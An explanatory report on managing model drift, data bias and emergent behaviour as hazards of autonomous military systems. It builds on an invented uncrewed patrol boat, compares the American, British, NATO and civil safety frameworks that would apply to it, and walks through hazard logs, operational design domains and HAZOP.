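# Managing model drift, data bias and emergent behaviour as hazards of autonomous military systems

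## Defence hazard management and what learning changes

Autonomous military systems are vehicles, vessels, aircraft and weapons that carry out tasks without continuous human control. Programmers used to write explicit rules for much of their behaviour, but developers now increasingly produce it by training software on data such as photographs, radar returns and recordings of earlier missions. A trained system can fail because conditions change after it enters service (model drift), because its training data misrepresented the world (data bias), or because parts that each worked in testing behave unexpectedly together (emergent behaviour).

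The people who have to control these hazards mostly work in system safety, the branch of engineering concerned with finding the ways a system could hurt someone and deciding what to do about each. Its central text in the United States is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard engineers call MIL-STD-882E. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in the briefing *MIL-STD-882E* that the Department amended the standard in September 2023 to cover civilian harm, and that a technical working group had listed 62 gaps in it. The standard's basic vocabulary is still in use.

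### A patrol boat and the words for what can go wrong

In this invented example, a navy uses an eleven-metre uncrewed boat to patrol the approaches to a harbour at up to twenty knots. Fishermen, water taxis and families in inflatables use the same water. The boat's radar detects steel ships well but low wooden or rubber craft badly, so the navy relies on a camera to find the small ones. A classifier, which is software that assigns each image to a category, labels what the camera shows as small civilian craft, large vessel, buoy or open water. Its developers trained it on labelled photographs instead of writing down what a skiff looks like. Hand-written navigation rules then use the label to set course and speed. When the label is "small civilian craft", they make the boat give way, meaning that it slows or turns to keep clear. An operator ashore watches several such boats over a radio link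 and can stop any of them.

Suppose the classifier labels a grey skiff as open water. With no detected vessel to give way to, the boat follows its rules, holds its course and runs the skiff down.

Safety engineers divide this story into a causal factor, a hazard and a mishap. The wrong label is a *causal factor*, which the Department of Defense defines as one or several mechanisms that trigger a hazard. The *hazard* is the resulting condition, in which the boat is under way and will not give way to a craft in its path. The collision is the *mishap*, the accident that causes death, injury, damage or loss. A hazard can occur many times without a mishap, because the skiff's helmsman usually looks up and turns. The *Body of Knowledge definitions* from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York describe a hazard as a condition that can become an accident through "a sequence of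 normal events and actions". Once the boat is in that state, a collision can therefore happen without anything else failing.

*Severity* is the size of the possible harm, and *probability* is the likelihood of the mishap. Risk combines the two, usually in a matrix. A classifier's error rate measures how often it assigns the wrong label, not how likely a collision is, so it is not yet a risk figure, although people new to the field often read it as one.

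A *control* ("mitigation measure" in the American standard) either eliminates the hazard or makes the mishap less likely or less severe. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Engineers maintain a *hazard log* (a "hazard tracking system" in American usage), which records each hazard with its causes, controls, risk rating and owner.

A risk assessment may be enough for a simple activity. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2024), part of the British defence safety rules, says it may not be enough for an aircraft, a ship or a weapon system, because the risks of a complex system accumulate and affect one another. The Ministry therefore uses *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The hazard log supplies part of the evidence, and the safety case must include the reasons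 why that evidence is enough.

British law also requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The person in control of the activity can stop adding safety measures only if they can show that any further measure would take money, time and effort grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If a second camera would prevent many of the patrol boat's possible collisions for a modest sum, the navy cannot leave it off merely because the boat already meets its specification.

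The Ministry of Defence warns that a risk may still be high after every reasonable measure has reduced it to ALARP, so its duty holders must also judge whether the risk is tolerable, and therefore whether to run the activity at all. The Ministry may accept otherwise unacceptable risks in combat or to save a life. US Department of Defense programmes must reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, and an official with the right authority must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. On paper, British managers must do more to justify each control they leave out.

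### Autonomy, AI and the learned component

People often use "autonomy" and "AI" as synonyms, which causes problems in safety work. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as delegation, in which a machine performs an assigned task without external control. AI is one way to achieve this. Machine learning is the subset of AI in which machines learn from data without explicit programming, but AI can also consist of hand-written rules. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the British defence research laboratory Dstl, instead includes the use of AI in its definition of autonomy. Anyone who moves a requirement from an American document to a British one should check which definition each document uses.

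The *learned component*, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, matters most for the hazards here. The patrol boat's classifier is one. A fully crewed frigate could carry the same classifier as an aid to its lookouts, and would then have a learned component but almost no autonomy. Autonomy can also be old and safe. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, where barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. The patrol boat combines delegated decisions with a learned component, and it operates in open water with no barriers around it.

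Learning also breaks the traceability that software safety has long depended on. For conventional code, an engineer writes a requirement, a designer divides it into smaller ones, and a programmer writes code to implement them. A reviewer can then trace each requirement to the lines that implement it, and each line back to its requirement. For the classifier, tracing stops at the requirement "recognise small civilian craft". Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs match the labels often enough, and a reviewer cannot find the requirement for skiffs in any of those numbers. The training examples take the place of objectives that, as McDermid and colleagues put it, are "not directly defined".

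The American standard covers such a component because it defines software to include computer data as well as instructions, but the component is hard to review. The standard requires a scrupulous code check for any function rated as critical. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, describe the difficulty this creates for the office that certifies the US Navy's weapons as safe, and call the check impractical for machine learning. They propose redesigning the function so that a person takes part in it, which lowers its rating and therefore the level of code checking required.

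That satisfies the rule, but the classifier is as opaque as before, and safety now depends on someone ashore noticing its mistakes. McDermid and colleagues point out that sharing control of a road vehicle between driver and machine may be riskier than much fuller automation, because people supervise machines poorly and handovers go wrong. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that without an operator in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

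Those testers need to state where their results hold. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of stated conditions in which a system has been shown to perform acceptably. For the patrol boat, it might be daylight, visibility above two kilometres, waves below one metre, and the harbour approaches where the developers took their photographs (again invented). The term comes from self-driving cars. McDermid and colleagues prefer "operational domain model" for the same idea in other fields, meaning the context in which developers intend the system to work safely. The definition used here is stricter because it also requires evidence that the system performs acceptably in those conditions.

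The UK Ministry of Defence's policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) calls for reliable performance within the ODD, according to *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The boat can still end up outside the ODD, for example if fog arrives during a patrol, so the safety case has to cover what the boat does then.

### Drift, bias and emergent behaviour

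*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. *Model drift* is the loss of performance in service that distribution shift causes over time. If local fishermen change from painted wooden boats to low grey plastic ones, the change in the boats is the shift, and the resulting fall in the share of them that the classifier recognises is the drift. The classifier itself has not changed. Writers often fail to separate the cause from the effect. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, list "degradation", "model drift", "data drift" and "decay" as names for the loss of accuracy, but they also use "data drift" for the change in conditions and count a change of military uniform as model drift. The distinction is useful because a shift may do no harm. For example, a classifier may still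 recognise buoys after the harbour authority repaints them. Performance can also fall when developers retrain or replace a model and the new one does worse at something the old one did acceptably. This is an *update regression*, which does not count as drift here.

*Data bias* is a systematic way in which training or test data misrepresent the conditions of use. Suppose the developers took most of their photographs at a marina in July. Their data would include plenty of white yachts but hardly any wooden skiffs, so the classifier would be weak on skiffs from its first day at sea, even if nothing in the world had changed. Policy documents use "bias" in other senses too. The Department of Defense guidebook cites a presidential order against "ideological bias" in AI and an international declaration that asks states to minimise "unintended bias". AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence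 (AI) in Defence*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists "bias and harm mitigation" among the British principles, where the concern is largely ethical. Engineers sometimes use the term more narrowly than this report does. Nagy and Miller reproduce a list of causes of failure that has separate entries for biased, incomplete and unrepresentative data sets. Here, all three count as data bias if the fault is systematic. Nagy and Miller's example of a mislabelled item, a navigation point marked as 1,500 feet high when it is 1,500 metres, is a single error, but it would be a bias if the same mistake occurred at every point in the data set.

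*Emergent behaviour* is system-level behaviour that tests of the separate parts did not predict. For example, two patrol boats might meet in a narrow channel after each has passed its test for giving way to a craft that holds a steady course. Although no component is faulty, each boat turns aside for the other, turns back when the path looks clear, and turns aside again, while the fishing boats behind them run out of room. Colijn and Podar use the term more widely, for a single system that develops strategies its designers never programmed. American policy on autonomous weapons, which the Department of Defense guidebook reprints, requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" without limiting it to either case.

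### What belongs in the hazard log

Model drift, data bias and emergent behaviour are all hazards in the ordinary sense of the word. In strict safety language, drift and bias are causal factors, and the hazard is the state they produce, such as a boat that does not give way. Emergent behaviour can be either a hazard or a cause. The two boats weaving across the channel are a hazardous state, whereas an unforeseen interaction between the camera's automatic exposure and the classifier would be another cause of a missed skiff.

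This may look like pedantry until someone has to fill in the log. An entry that reads "Hazard: model drift" has no accident attached to it, so nobody can give it a severity. Drift in the recognition of buoys may cost the navy some paint, while the same drift for skiffs may kill a family. An entry for the patrol boat could look like this instead:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Boat under way does not give way to a small civilian craft in its path |
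| Mishap | Collision, with death or injury aboard the small craft |
| Causal factors | Model drift after local boats change; too few skiffs in the training data; salt on the lens; an error in the steering rules |
| Controls | Lower speed near moorings; checks on the classifier in service; operator's stop command |
| Risk | Severity and probability of the collision, before and after controls |
| Owner | A named safety manager |

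Several causes are now recorded under one hazard, so the official who accepts the risk sees all of it. A log with separate entries for drift, bias and dirty lenses would split the risk of the same collision into parts, each of which might look small enough to accept. How the hazard is defined also affects the choice of controls. Retraining the classifier is the obvious remedy for "drift", but defining the hazard as "does not give way" also brings in controls such as a lower speed near the moorings, which helps whatever the cause of the camera's error. Retraining then addresses only one causal factor, so the entry stays open.

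The table includes the steering rules because a system can make wrong decisions even when its picture of its surroundings is perfect. McDermid and colleagues analyse such decisions separately from errors in the picture itself. A team that attends only to the learned component will miss the faulty decisions.

The Department of Defense standard requires a hazard tracking system to record at least hazards, mishaps, risk assessments, mitigation measures, status, verification and acceptance, but not causal factors. Task 106, an optional part of the standard, adds the causal factor, the software release and the person who must act. If a contract cites the standard without naming any task, only the minimum binds the contractor, who then does not have to record drift or bias as causes. For a system with a learned component, the buyer should specify Task 106.

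### How much of this is new

A safety engineer could object that these hazards are not unique to systems that learn. Conventional software also meets changed conditions. A radar programmed to ignore echoes below a certain strength, with steel boats in mind, may miss fibreglass boats when they arrive. A lookout who trained on one coast may miss the fishing craft of another. Two crewed ships trying to avoid each other in a channel can both turn to the same side, and then do it again. The 2012 standard supports this objection. Its definitions contain no term for training data or models, but the Department of Defense already warned in it that experience after fielding may reveal new hazards or show that a known risk is higher than previously thought. The standard also included a task for analysing hazards across several connected systems.

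The objection is largely right. Both learned and conventional systems face changed conditions and surprising interactions, and they differ only in degree, though the difference can be large. A human crew uses its understanding of context to fill in what its orders leave out, and McDermid and colleagues regard the machine's lack of that understanding as the most fundamental difficulty in assuring autonomy. They also hold that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", which need to be extended rather than replaced.

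The difference in kind is narrower and concerns what an engineer can do after the first missed boat. With the radar rule, she can find the line of code, read the threshold, work out which other craft fall below it, and change it knowing roughly what else will change. The classifier has no such line. She can run more tests and collect more photographs, but she learns how it handles other craft only by trying them, and retraining it to recognise the skiffs may alter its response to something else. Data bias is new in the same way. A conventional specification can also leave things out, but a reviewer can read it and notice the gap. When training photographs take the place of that specification, a reviewer cannot as easily notice which ones are missing.

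Nobody can trace a requirement through a human lookout's brain either, yet navies have trusted lookouts for centuries on the strength of training, examination and supervised experience. But a lookout knows what a boat is and why people go out in one, and can report being unsure about a grey shape ahead. Lookouts also differ from one another, whereas every boat running the same classifier has the same blind spot. Accident and trial data would be needed to establish how often a classifier would miss a craft that a human would have caught. McDermid and colleagues argue from engineering principle and give no accident rates for either humans or classifiers.

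## Choosing the frameworks that apply

A navy preparing the patrol boat for service will find more than a dozen published documents on AI, autonomy or system safety that might apply to the boat. Most of them are not binding on anyone in the project. The safety manager has to identify the binding ones before filling in the hazard log, because the log must comply with them. The manager can also use material from the others, but doesn't have to.

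### Whom each document binds

Defence departments issue policy to their own people. American directives and manuals bind the armed services and defence agencies, and the British AI policy, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, binds all Ministry of Defence staff. The private firm that builds the patrol boat's classifier has to meet these policies' requirements only if they are written into its contract.

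Whether a standard applies also depends on the contract. When a contract requires the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, the contractor must follow at least Sections 3 and 4, which contain the definitions and general requirements. Guidance is not binding, although an assessor may well ask why a team ignored it.

Britain has a weak point in turning policy into contract terms. In *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Luke Pollard (2025) said that AI bought from outside must meet the same standards as AI developed within the Ministry. But *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Ministry's duty to monitor a model's performance is not yet written into concrete contract terms. If that is right, a supplier could deliver a classifier that passes its acceptance test and have no further obligation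 to the navy when the local fishermen change their boats. JSP 936 (paragraph 203) only recommends considering long-term support in contracts, including access to the data and the models. A project team that will want the training photographs in three years should ask for them before signing.

The wording of a clause matters as much as the status of the document. The Ministry of Defence uses "must" for a compulsory action and "should" for recommended good practice. Under paragraph 141 of JSP 936, a project must carry out a hazard analysis to find the hazards that its use of AI introduces, and that analysis should include data failure modes if the system uses machine learning. A team could therefore meet the compulsory requirement without asking how the boat would behave if its training data had too few photographs of skiffs. Paragraph 69 partly addresses this by requiring the team to analyse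 its data for unwanted bias, but it is in the ethics chapter, which a safety engineer may never read.

To rule out many documents without reading them closely, the manager needs to know which government will accept the risk, whether the system carries a weapon, how the developers trained each learned component, and which standards the contract already cites.

### The American documents

MIL-STD-882E covers hazards in any system whose contract cites it, armed or unarmed, from design to disposal. It treats the patrol boat's classifier simply as software. In 2024 DeLuca and Vega described a plan, subject to approval, for the Air Force to prepare and publish a revision, 882F, in increments and then decide on a further edition, 882G. In June 2026 a commercial standards catalogue listed the US Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the most current edition. For now, a contract therefore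 has to cite 882E, and the project has to add its own requirements for training data.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board. It does not cover an unarmed patrol boat. If the navy later mounts a machine gun on the boat, the directive may apply even if the classifier and steering rules have not changed, so the safety manager should then reassess all the frameworks to determine which apply.

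The directive is also about to change, if it has not changed already. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and argued that it should tighten the definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". A project team should check the Department's Directives Division website for the current edition before quoting the 2023 text.

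The most specific American rules on learned components are in Manual 5000.101, the US Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). Operational testing checks whether a system does its job under realistic conditions. Live-fire testing checks how well it survives attack and, for a weapon, how well it destroys targets. The Manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, armed or unarmed, that the Department buys through its acquisition system.

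The Manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The Department intends to extend the Manual when test procedures for these types mature, so the project should check for an amended edition of the Manual too. The patrol boat's classifier is within scope because it learned from labelled photographs. If the developers replaced the hand-written navigation rules with a steering program trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, that program would fall outside the Manual, although it would be harder to test than the rules it replaced. MIL-STD-882E would still apply to it.

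The boundary of the scope is also unclear. Generative AI is excluded, yet test plans must account for conditions that might lead to "hallucinations", which the glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

In February and September 2025, the Department also published guidebooks on developmental testing, which looks for faults while engineers can still change the design cheaply. They include the guidebook on autonomous systems that supplied the definition of autonomy as delegation. The guidebooks are advisory, so a programme office may depart from them, but they are a convenient place to find binding clauses with commentary. The Manual makes the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for issuing further guidance on testing AI (paragraph 2.6.b). *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*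 (2026), an analysis of the Department's route for buying software, supports the case for such guidance because it finds that buyers of AI have to consider distribution shift, monitoring and changing operational contexts, for which static test accuracy is not enough.

### The British documents

JSP 936 Part 1 has a much wider scope than the American Manual. It covers, for example, object recognition software, reinforcement learning in autonomous systems and large language models in personnel work (paragraph 11), but excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools. New projects must apply it from the outset. Older AI should comply as far as possible, and where it cannot, the team must assess and manage the additional risk. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and the Ministry promises a review at least every two years, so the next is due by November 2026.

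JSP 936 leaves the management of risk to an existing policy, JSP 892 (paragraph 6), and places the safety risks of AI in the ordinary safety case and risk assessments (paragraph 191). The patrol boat's collision hazard therefore stays in the same log, under the same owner, as it would for a boat with no learned component.

JSP 936 does add an *ethical* risk rating with five levels, from minor to critical, which decides who approves the project. Projects rated minor or moderate are approved within the part of the Ministry that runs them. Major ones go to defence-level oversight, and severe or critical ones go to the second permanent secretary, one of the Ministry's most senior officials, or exceptionally to ministers. The rating covers psychological harm and discrimination as well as physical harm, so it would be a mistake to copy it into the hazard log as the risk of collision.

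For safety engineering, paragraph 23 refers to two older standards. Defence Standard 00-055 (2021) is the primary standard for software, and the only kind of AI it addresses is machine learning. Defence Standard 00-056 (2023) covers safety management for the whole system. On the patrol boat, 00-055 would apply to the classifier and the steering software, and 00-056 to the boat, its radio link and its operator ashore. Paragraph 192 calls for evidence of compliance with both "where appropriate", so the project would have to justify omitting either one.

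Practical guidance is arriving piecemeal. Burges Salmon reports that the Defence AI Centre, the Ministry's technical hub for AI, published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* in 2026. It goes through an AI system's life cycle stage by stage and indicates what evidence the Ministry expects from developers and suppliers. In the November 2024 text of JSP 936, the Ministry also promised a Part 2 with detailed guidance. *Supporting Resources*, a reading list on a military ethics website, now includes a Part 2 titled *Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit*. Judging by the title, it will help a team more with the approval rating than with the hazard analysis.

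In its cover note to JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), also from the Ministry, records that each of the Ministry's component organisations has already nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for AI assurance there.

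*AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, reviews the requirements of the JSP 936 directive one by one and sorts the problems of applying them into eight areas. According to the machine-written summary in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, these include the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, the interaction between people and AI, and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive is a sound foundation for governance but that methods, guidance and organisational skills still have to catch up. Because their review is an interpretation of the text, it can show where the wording leaves a team without an answer, but not how often real projects have that problem.

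Paragraph 6 of the directive requires confidence in a system to match the reliance that people place on it, but does not provide a scale of dependability, so assessors can disagree about how much evidence is enough. If the developers had tested the classifier on 500 photographs of skiffs (an invented figure), one assessor could accept that as enough and another could ask for ten times as many, and both could cite paragraph 6.

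### Allied and civil documents

NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use, which the allies adopted in 2021, include reliability, governability and bias mitigation. They are high-level government commitments and contain no criteria for testing a system. A certification standard for responsible AI would be more useful to a project, and NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing one when the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936. Until allies agree on such a standard, a project that shares its system should compare definitions with its partners early on, because even "lethal autonomous weapon system" has no agreed international meaning (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

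The European Defence Agency, which helps EU member states cooperate on defence, covers risk in an annex to its work on trustworthy AI. The annex is advisory, because the Agency has no authority over a national navy's safety decisions. The EU's AI Act does not bind the navy either, because Article 2(3) exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption does not cover the same classifier when a supplier sells it to civilian ports.

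Two civil frameworks often appear in contracts and tenders. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the American standards institute, is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) is international guidance that adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. British policy, in paragraph 26 of JSP 936, recommends civil standards where possible and military ones for what the Ministry calls the "military delta", the difference between the conditions a civil product was made for and those of military use.

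For a patrol boat in a peacetime harbour, the difference from a civil vessel may be small. The people it could kill are fishermen and families, and a civil ferry with the same camera would endanger them in the same way.

The gap between civil frameworks and military needs grows in combat. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, stresses that an enemy actively tries to break a component that engineers tested under benign conditions. Civil frameworks do discuss attacks, and NIST counts security and resilience among the qualities of trustworthy AI, but they offer far less guidance on systems that have to keep working under attack. A civil boat whose camera becomes unreliable can usually stop. A naval boat that stops under fire may be lost and expose the ships behind it, so paragraph 209 of JSP 936 tells teams to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational",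 that is, carry on in some reduced form. NIST also leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk, whereas a commander needs to know who may accept a higher risk to civilians for a military purpose, and within what limits. Civil frameworks also treat injury to people as something to prevent, so they don't provide for a system that is meant to cause it. The Ministry separates unintended harm from intended military effect in paragraph 55.

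*White paper* also makes the broader criticism that existing safety certification assumes deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. This criticism applies only loosely to the patrol boat, because a classifier that nobody retrains will normally give the same photograph the same label. The harder problem for certification is that engineers can find out how the classifier will label a new photograph only by trying it.

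### The three problems compared

The table shows how six of these documents treat the three problems. "Must", "should" and "may" follow the original wording.

| Document | Model drift | Data bias | Emergent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Section 4: hazard management continues while the system is in use | Section 3: data count as software | Optional Task 209: hazards across connected systems |
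| Directive 3000.09, 2023 edition | General aim of making failures rarer and less harmful | Through the Department's AI ethical principles | Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" |
| Manual 5000.101 | Must support evaluation of its effects (3.3.c); must enable timely detection of data drift (4.3.b(6)) | Should use representative data (3.2.b(1)(a)); may evaluate the model for bias (3.2.b(2)(b)) | Must characterise it (3.2.b(3)(f)) and document it (3.7.b(6)) |
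| JSP 936 Part 1 | Must monitor the environment (179) and performance (180) | Must analyse data, algorithms and models (69); data should be complete and balanced (157) | Must consider effects between systems (82) |
| NATO principles | Reliability | Bias mitigation | Governability |
| NIST framework | Measure 2.4: monitoring in use | Measure 2.11: fairness and bias | Measure 3.1: tracking of "emergent" risks |

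The British and American requirements differ most on bias. Britain requires an analysis for unwanted bias, whereas the American Manual lists evaluating a model for bias among the things that testing "may" include. The Manual does require a data management plan, and test plans must describe how well the data cover the expected operating conditions (4.1.b(2)). An American team would therefore have to record that its photographs came mostly from a marina in July, but it could proceed without measuring how this affected the recognition of skiffs.

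The American wording on emergent behaviour is stronger but may not cover two patrol boats weaving across a channel. The Manual's glossary confines the term to interactions "within a complex AI system", and paragraph 3.2.b(3)(f) concerns a system that "learns and changes its behavior" from the data it meets. The boats are two separate systems, and neither learns at sea. Paragraph 82 of JSP 936 fits them better because it covers "inter-system emergent effects" and failures that spread from one system to the next, but it requires only that somebody consider these effects and failures. NIST uses "emergent" differently, to describe risks that newly appear from any cause.

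The term "model drift" can also mislead, because JSP 936 uses it differently from this report. Paragraph 172 requires tests after an update to show that "unwanted emergent effects such as catastrophic forgetting and model drift" have not occurred. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill when a model learns a new one. This report calls any damage that an update causes an update regression, and the monitoring duties in paragraphs 179 and 180 deal with what it calls drift. A British project should list all three paragraphs in its compliance matrix. Otherwise, someone may read "model drift" in paragraph 172 and assume that the tests after each update fulfil the monitoring duties.

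### The patrol boat's documents

If the invented boat is unarmed and British, JSP 936 Part 1 binds the project team from the start. JSP 892 governs risk management, and the existing safety policies govern the safety case. The contract should cite Defence Standards 00-055 and 00-056 and turn three recommendations into obligations on the supplier: the analysis of data failure modes in paragraph 141, the data properties in paragraph 157 and the continued access to data and models in paragraph 203. The team can use the practitioner handbook as a guide to the evidence. It could also borrow the American Manual's duty to document unexpected or emergent behaviour during tests, because JSP 936 has no requirement as direct.

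The contract for an American version of the boat needs to cite MIL-STD-882E with Task 106, so that the supplier records causal factors, and Task 209, so that someone analyses two boats together. Manual 5000.101 applies to the classifier. Directive 3000.09 does not apply until the boat carries a weapon, but the team can adopt the analysis of emergent behaviour that it requires early with little effort, which avoids a second round of tests if a gun is added later. The team should also adopt paragraph 69 of JSP 936 and make the bias analysis compulsory for itself.

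The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894 add little to the defence documents in either case. They are worth citing when the supplier is a civil company that already works to them, because its existing records can serve as evidence. The team itself still has to write the part on how military use differs from civil use.

This selection is deliberately small. Each extra framework in a contract adds its own terms and reports, and the Ministry warns its organisations against duplicating processes. A project that cites all thirteen frameworks will spend time on cross-reference tables. A manager under pressure from an auditor may still prefer to cite more, which mostly adds paperwork as long as the hazard log remains the single record of risk.

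### Gaps that remain

A project that complies with every binding clause must still set its own numbers. JSP 936 requires monitoring at "an appropriate rate", and the Manual requires "timely" detection of data drift. Neither document states how large a fall in the recognition of skiffs would justify recalling the boats. The omission is reasonable because any single figure would be wrong for most systems, but it means the safety manager must choose a threshold and defend it.

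The documents are falling behind newer kinds of AI. The Manual excludes them, Defence Standard 00-055 does not cover AI beyond machine learning, and JSP 936 includes them, but its tools are still in development. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) deals with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. It questions several assumptions behind military testing, including that engineers can specify what the system may do, that it stays stable after the test, and that people can supervise it. The patrol boat has no such agent on board. But if the operator ashore starts using one to assign boats to patrol areas, the agent will influence where every boat goes, and the boat's own test results will not cover the agent's choices. *White paper* foresees a related difficulty with systems that keep adapting in service,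 because the evidence then describes an earlier version of the model.

The frameworks also assign little responsibility for interactions between systems. Within a single British organisation, the Responsible AI Senior Officer must make sure that somebody captures risks arising from other AI projects (paragraph 104), but the Ministry describes technical interoperability with coalition partners as "a live discussion". If a British patrol boat and an allied one weave across the same channel, each navy can have a complete hazard log and a signed safety case without either having recorded the risk that the two boats collide.

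## Finding the hazards

Once the project team knows which documents it must follow, it can start filling in the hazard log. The team writes down the operational design domain in measurable terms, lists the functions the learned component performs, and asks how each one can fail. It then traces every failure to a hazard of the whole system and records the result with a named owner. Engineers developed most of these methods on chemical plants, aircraft and conventional code, but the methods also work on a boat with a learned classifier if the team adds some questions.

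### Writing the operational design domain

The ODD comes first because test results hold only inside it. Lloyd's Register's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* includes environmental, geographical and operational conditions in a ship's ODD. Each condition needs a limit, a way to check the limit at sea, and a response when the boat passes it. For the patrol boat the list might look like this (all figures invented):

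| Condition | Limit | Check | Response outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Sun at least 5° above the horizon | Clock and position | Boat returns to base |
| Visibility | Above 2 km | Visibility sensor | Boat slows to 5 knots and alerts the operator |
| Waves | Below 1 m | Motion sensor | Boat returns to base |
| Area | Charted harbour approaches | Satellite positioning | Boat turns back |
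| Traffic | Craft types in the test photographs | Operators' weekly tally | Safety manager reopens the log |
| Supervision | At most four boats per operator | Control room software | Surplus boat returns to base |

The traffic row matters most for model drift and is the hardest to check. The classifier is the only equipment aboard that could detect a new kind of fishing boat, and it may be unable to recognise one, so people ashore have to count the traffic.

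Strictly speaking, the supervision row belongs to the operational envelope, Lloyd's Register's term for the ODD plus system configurations, changes of state and the division of tasks between people and automation. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted the *MASS Code*, a safety code for autonomous commercial ships (IMO, 2026). The code has a section on both the envelope and the ODD, and a navy can reuse its headings.

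The limits should sit well inside the tested range. Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, warn that even a slight departure from the operating domain can significantly change a learned component's success rate. If the developers tested the boat in waves of up to 1.3 metres, a limit of one metre leaves some margin. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, also suggest a safety margin, but they call validating an ODD an open research question. The team cannot prove that its list includes every condition that matters. For example, the table has no row for glare on wet rubber, which might cause more classification errors than waves do.

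### Asking how each function fails

In a *functional hazard analysis*, the team lists a system's functions, supposes that each is absent, wrong or badly timed, and writes down the worst credible result. The patrol boat's classifier has at least three functions. It finds small craft so that the boat can give way, distinguishes ships from buoys so that the boat can leave the right distance, and reports open water so that the boat can hold its speed. The report of open water is easy to overlook because it looks like no result. A false report of open water may be more dangerous than a dead camera, because the developers can program the boat to stop when the picture goes blank.

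A *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, adds a fixed list of guide words. For each flow in the design, such as liquid in a chemical plant's pipe or, on the boat, a label passing to the steering rules, the team asks what "no", "more", "late" or "other than" would mean. The list keeps experienced people from considering only the failures they have already seen. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* accepts both methods for autonomous systems but notes that they may need more guide words. McDermid and colleagues describe a modified HAZOP that covers the limits of sensors and the typical errors of learned models.

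Five additional prompts suit the patrol boat:

| Prompt | Question | Possible answer for the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | What happens with something unlike the training data? | An inflatable under a tarpaulin still receives one of the four labels |
| Confident error | Can the output be wrong with a high score? | A grey skiff scores 97% as open water (invented), so a minimum score does not catch the error |
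| Missing class | What has no correct label? | A swimmer |
| Stale data | How old can the output be when the boat uses it? | At twenty knots, a label two seconds old is about twenty metres out of date |
| Conflicting agents | Who else acts on a different picture? | A second patrol boat turns towards the same gap |

Larwood and colleagues ask six questions about a machine's output, covering its accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness. The stability question, which is how much the output changes after a small change in the input, adds to the table. On the boat, it would expose a label that flickers between "buoy" and "small civilian craft" as the bow pitches. The bias question is only whether the errors have a persistent pattern, whatever the source, so a positive answer is a reason to look for data bias but does not establish it.

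The team then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. One failure is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. They trace it back to data at the edge of the system's operating range and to a sequence that keeps changing in response to small changes in the input. They also trace it forward to two possible effects: the controller may ignore the assistant from then on, or may accept its advice without understanding it. A week of false alarms could have either effect on the patrol boat's operator.

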